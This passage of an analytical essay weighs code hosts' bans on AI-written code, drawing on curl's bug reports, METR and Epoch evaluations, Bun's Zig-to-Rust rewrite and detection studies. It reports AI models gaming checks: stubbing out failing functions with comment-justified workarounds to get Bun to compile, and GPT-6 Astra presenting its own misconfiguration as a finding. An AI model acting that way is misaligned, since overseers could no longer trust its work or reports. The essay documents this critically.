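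But both changes caused trouble because they were enormous and duplicated something Drupal already had. A rule against submitting thousands of lines without first agreeing on the design would have stopped them, along with similar handwritten changes. Opponents of the proposal replied that reviewers should simply reject code that doesn't meet Drupal's standards, but that doesn't help reviewers much if it takes them 121 comments to find out whether the code does.

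### How curl's problem changed during 2026

curl has billions of installations, so a security flaw in it can affect a great many people. For over six years it ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported such flaws. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described the work this involved. Daniel Stenberg is curl's lead developer. In the months before September 2025, the project received three or four reports a week. A security team of seven assessed them, and a single report could occupy several members for anything from a few hours to several days.

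Many of the reports were made up. One described a crash in a function that didn't exist and offered invented output from a debugging tool as proof. Afroz and colleagues report that only about 5% of submissions were valid by July 2025.

Stenberg first tried milder measures. According to LWN's report on a talk he gave in 2026, he added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four people answered honestly, and then others stopped admitting it. He banned people who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Finally, curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

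Since then the invented reports have almost disappeared, but the workload has grown. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published in April, he wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. These figures allow a rough calculation:

| Approximate number per week | Mid-2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security reports | 3.5 | 7 |
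| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Other reports | 3.3 | 5.9 |

The share of valid reports tripled, but the team had to deal with more reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. More of these pointed to ordinary bugs, so the time spent reviewing them wasn't all wasted.

Better reports can also take longer to review. A maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function within minutes, but has to reproduce a plausible fault and work out whether an attacker could exploit it. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that higher-quality reports take more time and that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. In a May post quoted by Willison, he had written that his wife was worried about his working hours.

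By October, every recent report had involved AI to some extent, and for several days that month about ten arrived each day. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, complained that the reports were repetitive and ran to hundreds of lines, but said they often included a working demonstration of the fault, which used to be difficult to produce. curl had signed up for Anthropic's scanning service, which in November sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email and rated 44 of them as low in severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, thought that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same problems anyway.

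People have urged Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He refuses, because the reported flaws are real and leaving them unfixed would endanger curl's users. A ban on AI-written reports would save his team a lot of time, but the team would not hear about security holes that attackers can find with the same tools.

Unlike a report about existing code, a new feature can be turned down without making anyone less secure. curl has also had a steep recent rise in AI-assisted pull requests, with more uneven quality. In his weekly report of 24 October 2026, Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agents have produced. In response, curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

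### How far to trust maintainers' accounts

Accounts like these can show that AI-assisted contributions burden reviewers, and how. Anyone can look up the 121 comments on Drupal's website. Such accounts also reveal effects on reviewers that merge rates don't measure. Afroz and colleagues quote mentors who used to enjoy helping beginners because the mistakes in a first contribution showed what its author had misunderstood. With generated code, one mentor wrote, "it feels like we are doing free work for robots".

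Developers' accounts of troublesome AI-assisted submissions can't establish how common those submissions are, because people are more likely to write about a change that caused them trouble than one they dealt with quickly. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) analysed 1,154 posts in which developers discussed AI slop, and review problems were one of three main themes. Posts on that subject will contain a lot of complaints, so they show what bothers developers but not how many are bothered.

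Like the complaints from Zig's team, the accounts from GNOME and Drupal include no count of bad submissions made without AI. Stenberg's account is the most useful of the three because he reported rates over time, and because he announced that quality had improved after complaining about it for so long. But his figures cover only one unusually well-known project. In what he called an unscientific poll, maintainers of 27 others, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had noticed the same trend.

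### Whether a code host's ban relieves reviewers

A ban saves a catalogue's reviewers a full review for every submission it deters. When banned programs are submitted anyway, reviewers can still save much of the review time if they quickly recognise the programs as banned. This is a good practical argument for a ban if a catalogue has too few reviewers.

A code host, unlike a project, also stores code that nobody submits for review. Suppose someone generates a program, uploads it to Codeberg and never tells anyone about it. The program uses storage and perhaps build time, which may be reason enough for Codeberg to object. But no maintainer has to read it, however bad it is, so deleting it wouldn't save reviewers any time.

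AI-assisted code gives reviewers more work only when someone submits it to a project that other people maintain. Codeberg's clause barely affects such submissions, because it prohibits *projects* that consist mostly of generated code, and a large handwritten project that receives 5,000 generated lines is still mostly handwritten. SourceHut's ban does cover AI-assisted contributions, problem reports and emails, so it could spare some reviewers work, but it applies even when maintainers would be happy to receive them.

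Neither ban would have helped curl much. According to Stenberg's slides, curl keeps a backup of its code on Codeberg but receives security reports through HackerOne, a separate service for reporting flaws. Codeberg's rules likewise don't stop people from sending generated code to projects on GitHub.

Maintainers can set their own limits, and many want to. Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about possible responses, then asked 229 people who work on open-source software how likely they were to adopt each one. The three most popular were stricter automated checks before anyone reviews a change (73% likely or very likely), closing submissions without review if they have obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites (71%), and requiring contributors to show that they understand their changes (67%). A project can do all three without its host's help. Sixty percent also favoured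 fitting AI policy to a project's purpose and risks over adopting a universal rule.

Supporters of a host-wide ban can reply that separate rules for each project don't protect a shared resource. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) compare reviewers' time to a common pasture, which farmers can ruin together even though each gains from using it. Someone who sends generated changes to fifty projects benefits from any that are accepted, while the maintainers of all fifty spend time reviewing them. The researchers recommend shared norms based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities look after common resources.

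Ostrom's principles support Codeberg in one respect, since she found that people affected by rules should be able to help change them, and Codeberg's members voted. But she also found that rules should suit local conditions, and those conditions differ greatly between projects on a single host.

A host's rule could also make refusal easier. The Drupal maintainer who worried about being unfair could have pointed to it instead of justifying himself to a company director. Small projects without a policy would have one from the start. But refusing already seems fairly easy in most cases. Only 4.1% of contributors in Raskin and colleagues' study protested when maintainers marked or closed their pull requests. It is harder to work out whether a plausible change is any good. A host could also make a ban the default and let projects opt out, which would help hesitant maintainers without overruling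 the others.

The best argument for involving the host is that a project can refuse submissions but can't stop people from sending them. Click doesn't allow generative AI at all, yet its maintainers have marked 291 pull requests from 256 people as slop. A host can suspend someone who keeps ignoring projects' rules, limit how many pull requests a new account may open, or give maintainers better tools for blocking strangers, several of which GitHub has announced. Codeberg's guidelines already suggest that people who send generated contributions to projects that forbid them may be unwelcome. Enforcing that guideline would protect reviewers who don't want AI-assisted code and leave the rest free to accept it.

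A ban might also build trust across a whole platform. If contributors know that a host doesn't welcome generated code, those who rely on it may go elsewhere, and reviewers may be more willing to spend time on a newcomer. Drupal's experience weakly suggests that the kind of platform matters, but it isn't evidence for a ban on AI. The maintainer who collected its examples thought Drupal had so far escaped the flood on GitHub because registering on Drupal's own site takes some effort. That effort discourages careless people whatever tools they use. A better test would be to compare the submissions that projects on Codeberg received before and after July 2026 with those of similar projects on other hosts, and ask the maintainers how long they spent on them.

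## How good the code of the strongest models is

The newest models can write good code, even for programs of half a million lines, when an experienced programmer supervises them and the code is thoroughly tested. So AI-written code isn't necessarily bad. It is harder to tell how well the newest models code without supervision, because most studies of AI-assisted code cover older models.

### How old the evidence is

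A ban adopted in 2026 applies to code that people write now, but most of the code in the studies of defects and maintainability dates from 2024 and 2025.

| Study | Period covered | A leading model by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues (code handed to a new developer) | Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| He and colleagues (projects that adopted Cursor) | Adoption mostly August 2024 to March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
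| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (verified fixes) | First half of 2025 | Claude 4 Opus |
| Kraishan (reverts and security smells) | December 2024 to July 2025 | Claude 4 Opus |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues (bugs traced to commits) | Up to November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Milanese and colleagues (tests) | January 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| Xia and Miller (corrections and security warnings) | May 2025 to May 2026 | GPT-5.5 |

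All the code in the table predates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models in late 2026. Researchers can usually see which agent made a change but not which model the agent was running, so even the recent studies mix strong models with weaker ones.

Some of the older results probably understate the quality of current models' code. Leith, for example, found far fewer serious flaws in tests written by Claude models from 2026 than in tests written by their predecessors. But the quality of what people submit also depends on how they use a model. Programmers saw every line when a model could only complete a few, but an agent that works alone for hours produces more code than most people will read. The number of pull requests that maintainers marked as slop grew more than fivefold from January to July 2026, although the models improved during that time.

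### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Companies often advertise a model's programming ability with its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before someone fixed it, then writes a change. To succeed, the change must pass tests that failed before the original fix. It must also pass tests that already passed before the fix, which shows that it hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

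A maintainer wants code that is easy to change as well as correct. Suppose a project has one routine that turns dates into text, and someone reports that invoices show the wrong month. A model could fix this by writing a second date routine inside the invoice code. The invoices are now right and every test passes, but anyone who wants to change the date format later has to find and update both routines.

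METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often maintainers would turn down changes that pass the benchmark's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes written by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They didn't know which changes the models had written.

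The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

That figure is uncertain because the adjustment depends on just 47 human changes. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human work could easily be 55% or 80%. Going by METR's averages, the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI-written changes that had passed, so the adjusted rate could be from just under half to about two-thirds.

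The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at getting changes accepted, but many of its rejected changes passed the tests and were only badly written, where the older model's would have failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement over Claude 4 Opus was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

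A better model can make a reviewer's job harder for a while, because automated tests no longer catch its bad changes before anyone reads them.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, while people usually get comments from a reviewer and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The changes were also small, with human solutions averaging only about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in a smaller comparison that METR had published earlier. Changes of that size are closer to the submissions that exhaust reviewers, and they leave much more to get wrong.

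Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. In this sample, failing the tests indicated bad code much more reliably than passing them indicated good code.

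The newest model METR tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in September 2025. To find out how much of the gap is left, researchers would have to repeat the study with current models and let both the models and the human developers respond to a round of comments.

### The newest models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own employees' work. In one round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much information as a new employee would, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

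Only the interactive data tools are clearly software. The other tasks may also require code, to analyse data or run a trial experiment, but the result is a chart, a report or a research plan.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision every time.

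The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title. None met the standard for employees on any task, not even the two that top Epoch's general index of AI ability.

These sobering results are weak evidence about code. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. Epoch had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch removes each task once a model has mastered it, the models will keep failing the remaining ones, however much they improve.

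In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra was running a trial experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A code reviewer would recognize a similar mistake, in which a model writes a faulty function and then a test that expects the fault.

The results also depend on which model someone uses. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The model with the best overall score may not be the best at programming. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general index but scored 164 on the software benchmarks, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*,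 put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering. A platform receives code from whatever model each contributor uses, so a rule based on the best model would be too optimistic.

*MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that current models can also rebuild entire programs without access to the original source code. However, a program can behave exactly like the original and still be very hard to maintain.

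### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021, before he had a language model. He used Zig, a programming language whose own project now bans AI. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the program thoroughly would have needed about a year. At Anthropic's normal prices, the work would have cost around $165,000.

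Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. But his account is detailed and includes much that went wrong.

He wanted to change languages because of how Bun handled memory. In Zig, programmers have to write the instructions that release memory the program no longer needs. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Rust does much of this automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

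The translation went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions down as a guide.
2. He tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at the same time. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for reasons why the translation was wrong, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the first copy's reasoning.
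4. The copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then through the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and at that point nothing compiled. Most of the 11 days went into making the code work.

Sumner spent much of that time reading what the models were doing and changing their instructions. When he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and began writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. Someone who only checked whether the program compiled would have missed this problem. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

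The other safeguard was Bun's test suite, which doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the tests for the Zig version could also check the Rust version. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed that the tests were really running before he merged the new code.

Even so, by July Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. His team had fixed them all. In one case, a single line of code both added a file to a list and checked that this had worked. Zig runs such a line every time, but the Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of released programs, so the step that added the file was left out too. Everything worked in the version that developers test with, but in the released version, pages in some projects no longer updated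 properly when a programmer edited them. In another case, a model had put in a small number as a placeholder and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. The 128 and the 19 aren't a fair measure of the translation, though, because some of the improvements came from work the team did afterwards. In July the Rust version was still a preview for most users, so more faults may have turned up later, although Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on it since mid-June.

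Critics have focused on Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which marks code whose memory use the compiler can't fully check. BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days* summarises their complaint that the new code used the keyword more than 13,000 times, while a comparable project written purely in Rust used it 73 times. Sumner replied that Bun has to exchange data with large libraries written in C and C++, which Rust can't check. By his count, the marked passages make up about 4% of the code, and 78% of them are a single line long. The comparison with a pure Rust project is therefore unfair, but the compiler protects Bun less than one might expect of a Rust program.

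Others objected that AI had written, reviewed and merged the code. Sumner pressed the merge button himself and says he read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he couldn't have read a million new lines in 11 days. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 276 merges along the way. That fits Sumner's own totals and supports his description of the process, but it doesn't show how good the code is. Willison, who isn't involved in the project, called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

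Bun would be an awkward case for Codeberg. A model has now written most of Bun's code, which the clause forbids, but Bun also has the active community and long history that count in a project's favour under the informal guidelines.

GitHub has done a similar rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support. The AI bill was about $120,000, and the engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. But speed and cost don't show how good the code is, so Bun is the more useful example.

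Both projects had advantages that most vibe-coded programs lack. Their leaders were experts who could tell when a model was cheating. A rewrite can also be checked against the old program, which already does what the new one should. Someone who asks a model for a new program has no finished version to compare it with, and usually no large set of existing tests. Bun's success therefore doesn't show that the projects Codeberg complained about are any good.

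Bun is much better evidence against the claim that AI-written code must be bad. A ban on all programs written mostly by a model would exclude Bun, and a platform can't justify that on code quality unless it has found something worse in Bun than 19 repaired faults.

### Flaws that models find in existing software

Models are also finding many flaws in code that people wrote. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the number to language models (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The security firm Calif used AI to find a critical 12-year-old flaw in Java (Linford, *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, 2026), in code too old for a language model to have written.

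These discoveries make it harder to compare human and AI-written code. Most defect studies count a bug only when someone fixes it. If flaws in old human code stayed hidden because nobody had looked carefully enough, those studies made the code seem safer than it was. As models search more of it, the number of known human mistakes will rise, even though the code hasn't changed.

SourceHut's staff accept that models find real bugs, and they let programmers use a model to look for security holes but not to write the fix. Zig forbids both uses, while Codeberg's clause barely affects fixes to handwritten projects.

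SourceHut's rule therefore keeps the most valuable part, knowing that the flaw exists, but gives up some of the time a model would save in writing the fix. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to confirm a flaw, one hour to write the fix, and three hours to test and release it. If a model writes the fix and the maintainer reads it in half an hour, the total falls from six hours to five and a half. The saving is small for one flaw, but a team with a hundred of them would save 50 hours.

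Bun's developers save more than this because they have automated more of the work. A program feeds unusual input to Bun around the clock. When an input breaks something, Claude writes a pull request that reproduces the bug and fixes it, and a person reviews it. By July this had led to about 15 pull requests. A project on SourceHut could search for bugs the same way, but a person would have to write both the test and the fix.

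Writing fixes faster isn't always an advantage. Linford reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. If that is right, companies need more time for testing, and a model that writes fixes faster could add to the pressure to rush.

Delay is dangerous too, because attackers have the same tools. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, studied fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users. It worked out what the fixes were for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A ban on AI-written fixes doesn't affect this danger, which begins once a fix is public, but it can delay the fix and give attackers more time to find the flaw themselves.

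Blocking AI-assisted security fixes will do the most harm to projects whose maintainers are overworked or don't know the affected code well. A platform that bans AI-assisted code only because of its quality could exempt security fixes that a maintainer has checked and that come with a test reproducing the flaw.

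## Whether a ban on AI use would remove the poor code

A ban on AI-assisted code can improve quality only if AI use is a good predictor of poor code. Published revert rates for merged changes suggest that selecting changes by AI use is hardly better at finding poor code than selecting them at random. AI use may be a much better predictor among submissions that nobody has checked yet, but reviewers often can't tell who used a model, and Codeberg and SourceHut don't plan to search very hard for AI use. The best argument for a crude ban is that it can save reviewers from judging every case, which helps a catalogue far more than a code host.

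### A ban applied to 1,000 merged changes

A hypothetical project merges 1,000 changes in a year, 700 from people and 300 from agents. In Kraishan's study, people's merged pull requests had a revert rate of 11.5%. Among the agents, Codex had the lowest rate (6.1%) and Devin the highest (14.5%). The table assumes that everyone obeys the ban and nobody else does the agents' work.

| Invented project, published revert rates | If the agents are like Devin | If the agents are like Codex |
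|---|---|---|
| Reverts among people's 700 changes | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Reverts among agents' 300 changes | 43.5 | 18.3 |
| Overall revert rate without a ban | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| Overall revert rate with a ban | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Excluded changes that would have stood | about 256 | about 282 |

With agents like Devin, the ban lowers the revert rate by less than one percentage point, and the project loses about six lasting changes for every revert it avoids. With agents like Codex, the ban raises the revert rate because it removes the changes that were least likely to be reverted.

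Even in the first case, AI use is a weak marker of poor code. The ban catches 43.5 of the 124 changes that maintainers would have reverted, or 35%. Excluding 300 changes at random would catch 30%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad change does. Let a change that lasts be worth one unit to the project, let a reverted one do k units of harm, and let p be the revert rate. Accepting the changes pays off as long as

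```
1 − p > p × k,   or   k < (1 − p) / p
```

The project gains from accepting Devin's changes if a reverted change does less than 5.9 times as much harm as a lasting one does good. For people, the limit is 7.7. At three times as much harm, the project gains from both, and at ten times, it would be better off accepting changes from nobody. These revert rates support a ban on Devin but not on people only if the ratio is between 5.9 and 7.7.

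This example treats all reverts as equally bad and as the only sign of poor code. It also attributes the difference in revert rates to the agents, although Kraishan's agents and people worked partly in different projects. Finally, it assumes that the excluded work never gets done. If people found the time to write the 300 changes instead, and their changes were reverted at the usual rate for human work, the project would keep all that work and have nine fewer reverts than with Devin, or 16 more than with Codex.

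The example also leaves out the time spent reviewing submissions before they were merged or rejected, which is the Zig team's main complaint. It may not apply to repositories that nobody reviews, where the gap between generated and handwritten code could be much larger.

Unchecked submissions could easily look different. Suppose a catalogue receives 100 AI-assisted programs, 80 of them poor, and 200 handwritten ones, 60 of them poor. A ban would remove 80 of the 140 poor programs and only 20 good ones. In this invented example, AI use would be a useful marker of poor code, but neither GNOME nor Flathub has published the real numbers.

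AI use also becomes less useful for identifying bad programs as more programs involve it. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that in early 2026 nearly 30% of GitHub projects used coding agents, and 76% of new projects did. If those estimates are right, AI use does little to separate bad new programs from the rest.

### Traces that agents leave

Enforcing a ban requires finding out how the code was written. Agents can leave four kinds of traces. Some make commits from their own accounts. Others add a signature to the commit message, often as a trailer, a line at the end that names the agent as a co-author. The agent Aider can add "(aider)" to the developer's name. Many projects also contain an agent configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which holds instructions for Claude.

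Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for all four and checked 495 matches by hand. The percentages below come from data up to April 2026.

| Trace | Genuine matches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 100% | Most agent commits appear under a person's name |
| Signature in the commit message | 90.5% | Some agents don't sign, and people can remove signatures |
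| Tag in the author's name | 86.8% | Few agents use one |
| Configuration file | 92.0% | It doesn't show which code the agent wrote, if any |

A match is therefore usually right, but a search that relies on one kind of trace misses many commits. In the data up to late 2025, the researchers found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nobody knows how many more left no trace, so 850,157 is a minimum.

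Search results also depend on the agent. Cursor's configuration file appeared in 28,909 projects, but the researchers found no sign of Cursor in any commit. Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in the full AIDev collection but left traces in only 843 commits. AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with pull requests from Codex, and a search of commits found 37 of them. Many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name. A moderator who relied on commits would catch many users of Claude Code and almost no users of Codex, which had the lower revert rate in Kraishan's study.

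Developers can also hide traces of AI use. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, explain that Claude Code signs commits by default but developers can turn this off. They also found instruction files that tell the agent never to sign. More than 40% of the projects with signs of an agent had none in their commits, and about 20% of the projects with files for agents kept all of them out of the shared repository. Some of these developers may have been hiding their AI use, but others probably wanted to keep personal settings private.

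AI code completion is even harder to detect. It happens inside the programmer's editor, so Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether anyone used it. Code copied from a chat window leaves a trace only if the programmer mentions it. SourceHut's ban covers both completion and copied chat output.

Even where AI use is probably common, the share of contributions that show signs of it can be modest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests to open-source AI research projects, and describes this figure as a minimum.

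### Detecting AI from the code itself

If the history doesn't show whether a model wrote the code, a moderator could run a program that guesses from the code itself. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three such detectors on solutions to 18 programming problems. Each problem had one solution by a person and seven by different AI tools. Two of the detectors labelled almost everything as AI-written, including the human solutions.

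Asking a general-purpose model sometimes worked better. GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which tool had written the code. Claude Sonnet 5, asked the same direct question, was right only 33% to 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The test shows that a detector can fail badly on code from tools it wasn't built for. But it was small and the code came from old tools, so it doesn't show how well these methods would do on code from current agents.

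A detector can do much better when it has seen code from the same models before. The classifier in *SIEVE* (2026) found 97% of the AI-written snippets in its test, and 93% of the snippets it flagged really were AI-written. But about half of that test set was AI-written. From the published figures, one can work out that the classifier wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the human snippets. On a host where only a tenth of the code is AI-written, the result would look like this:

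| Invented example | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets checked | 100 | 900 |
| Snippets flagged | 97 | 76 |

Of the 173 flagged snippets, 44% would lead to false accusations, even under the favourable condition that the test used the same models as the training data. Codeberg's *Protecting Our FLOSS Commons from LLMs* already describes contributors facing false accusations of AI use. Automatic scanning with an error rate like this would produce many more.

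### Who obeys a ban, and who hides AI use

Codeberg won't spend much effort on automatic scanning, and SourceHut won't use detection tools at all. This is sensible because detection works so badly. But both bans then depend mostly on users' honesty, so their effect on code quality depends on which users obey.

Suppose that in the project with 1,000 changes, careful people made half of the 300 changes that used Devin, and 10% of those were reverted. Careless people made the other half, and 19% of those were reverted. The average revert rate would still be 14.5%.

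| Who stops sending AI-assisted changes | Changes left | Reverts | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 124 | 12.4% |
| Everyone | 700 | 80.5 | 11.5% |
| Only the careful people | 850 | 109 | 12.8% |
| Only the careless people | 850 | 95.5 | 11.2% |

Who complies with a ban can matter more than the average difference between agents and people. A ban that only careful people obey makes the remaining code worse, while one that drives away only careless people lowers the revert rate more than a ban everyone obeys.

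Both outcomes are plausible. Careful programmers are more likely to read the rules, but a participant in the KDE discussion pointed out that careless people's AI-assisted code is easier to recognise. This suggests that a ban works better at a catalogue, where someone reads every submission, than at a host that relies on an honour system. Even so, Codeberg notes that many people who send low-effort generated changes mean well, and some of them might stop if a host asked them to.

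*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) says that when developers credit AI tools, they are engaging in "strategic communication rather than simple transparency". On this view, they consider how others will react before admitting that they used a model. A ban gives them another reason to keep quiet, and so does SourceHut's threat to suspend people who lie, unless they expect SourceHut to find out. SourceHut has one advantage over a large host, because most of its users supported restrictions and those who dislike the rule can leave with the staff's help. Many of those who stay will therefore probably follow it willingly.

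### When a crude rule is worth having

Legal scholars distinguish between rules, such as "don't drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour", and standards, such as "don't drive at an unreasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of that work in advance when they write a rule, whereas a judge applying a standard does it afterwards, for each case. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it tends to be the better choice when similar cases come up often.

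A simple rule gets some cases wrong. A speed limit forbids a skilled driver from going faster on an empty road but allows a poor driver to go at 45 in thick fog. People accept these mistakes because judging each driver individually would take too much work.

This is the best reply to the example of the 1,000 changes, which counts every good change a ban excludes but leaves out the work of finding out which changes are good. Suppose reviewers at a catalogue receive 100 AI-assisted programs and need two hours to judge each one, but only six minutes to recognise that a model was involved.

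| Invented example | Judge each program | Reject all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 200 hours | 10 hours |
| Good programs lost, if 20 are good | 0 | 20 |
| Good programs lost, if 60 are good | 0 | 60 |

The ban saves 190 hours. If 20 of the programs are good, the catalogue loses one good program for every 9.5 hours saved. That may be acceptable when volunteers are exhausted and the programs are small conveniences. If 60 are good, the ban saves only about three hours per good program lost, which is harder to defend. The argument for a crude rule therefore gets weaker as AI-assisted code improves, even if reviewing it stays as slow.

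A ban on AI use saves time only if people can apply it quickly, and finding out whether someone used a model can take longer than finding out whether the code is good.

Codeberg's "mostly AI-written" clause is worded like a rule, but "mostly" is vague, as Ronacher complained, so moderators will have to apply it as a standard. Codeberg could draw a sharper line, as some projects have for other purposes. The game engine Godot, for example, presumes in its disclosure policy that changes of fewer than 15 lines are trivial, according to Hora and colleagues. But a limit on the share of commits with an agent's signature would miss Codex and reward anyone who turned signatures off. The image-processing library Kornia asks contributors to say whether their work is human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, but it acknowledges that the last two overlap and promises not to punish anyone over the difference.

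The argument that a simple rule saves work has a more basic problem in Codeberg's case. Codeberg's staff don't normally judge the quality of the code they store, so the ban doesn't spare them any quality reviews, and it adds the work of investigating whether code was written with AI.

**"Any assistance."** SourceHut's ban is much clearer than Codeberg's to the people who have to follow it, because programmers know whether they used a model and can decide before they start. But the ban is just as hard for staff to check, and it excludes more good code than either of the other two. Staff also consider exceptions, which brings back some of the case-by-case work. If they wanted only to keep out poor code, the ban would be far too broad.

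GNOME's reviewers can see unnecessary code or a call to a nonexistent function without knowing who wrote it. Several of the signs of AI use on their list are themselves faults, so rejecting a program for them removes poor code directly. Concealment is also less of a problem, because if a developer deletes pointless try-catch blocks to hide the use of a model, the reviewers still get the shorter, clearer code they wanted.

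The catch-all at the end of GNOME's list is weaker, because reviewers have to guess whether AI wrote the code, and the signs they rely on will go out of date as models change. GNOME could instead ban the faults themselves, whoever wrote the code. Reviewers would lose a quick way to reject a program that merely looks generated, but they could still stop reading once they had found several faults.

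### Narrower measures

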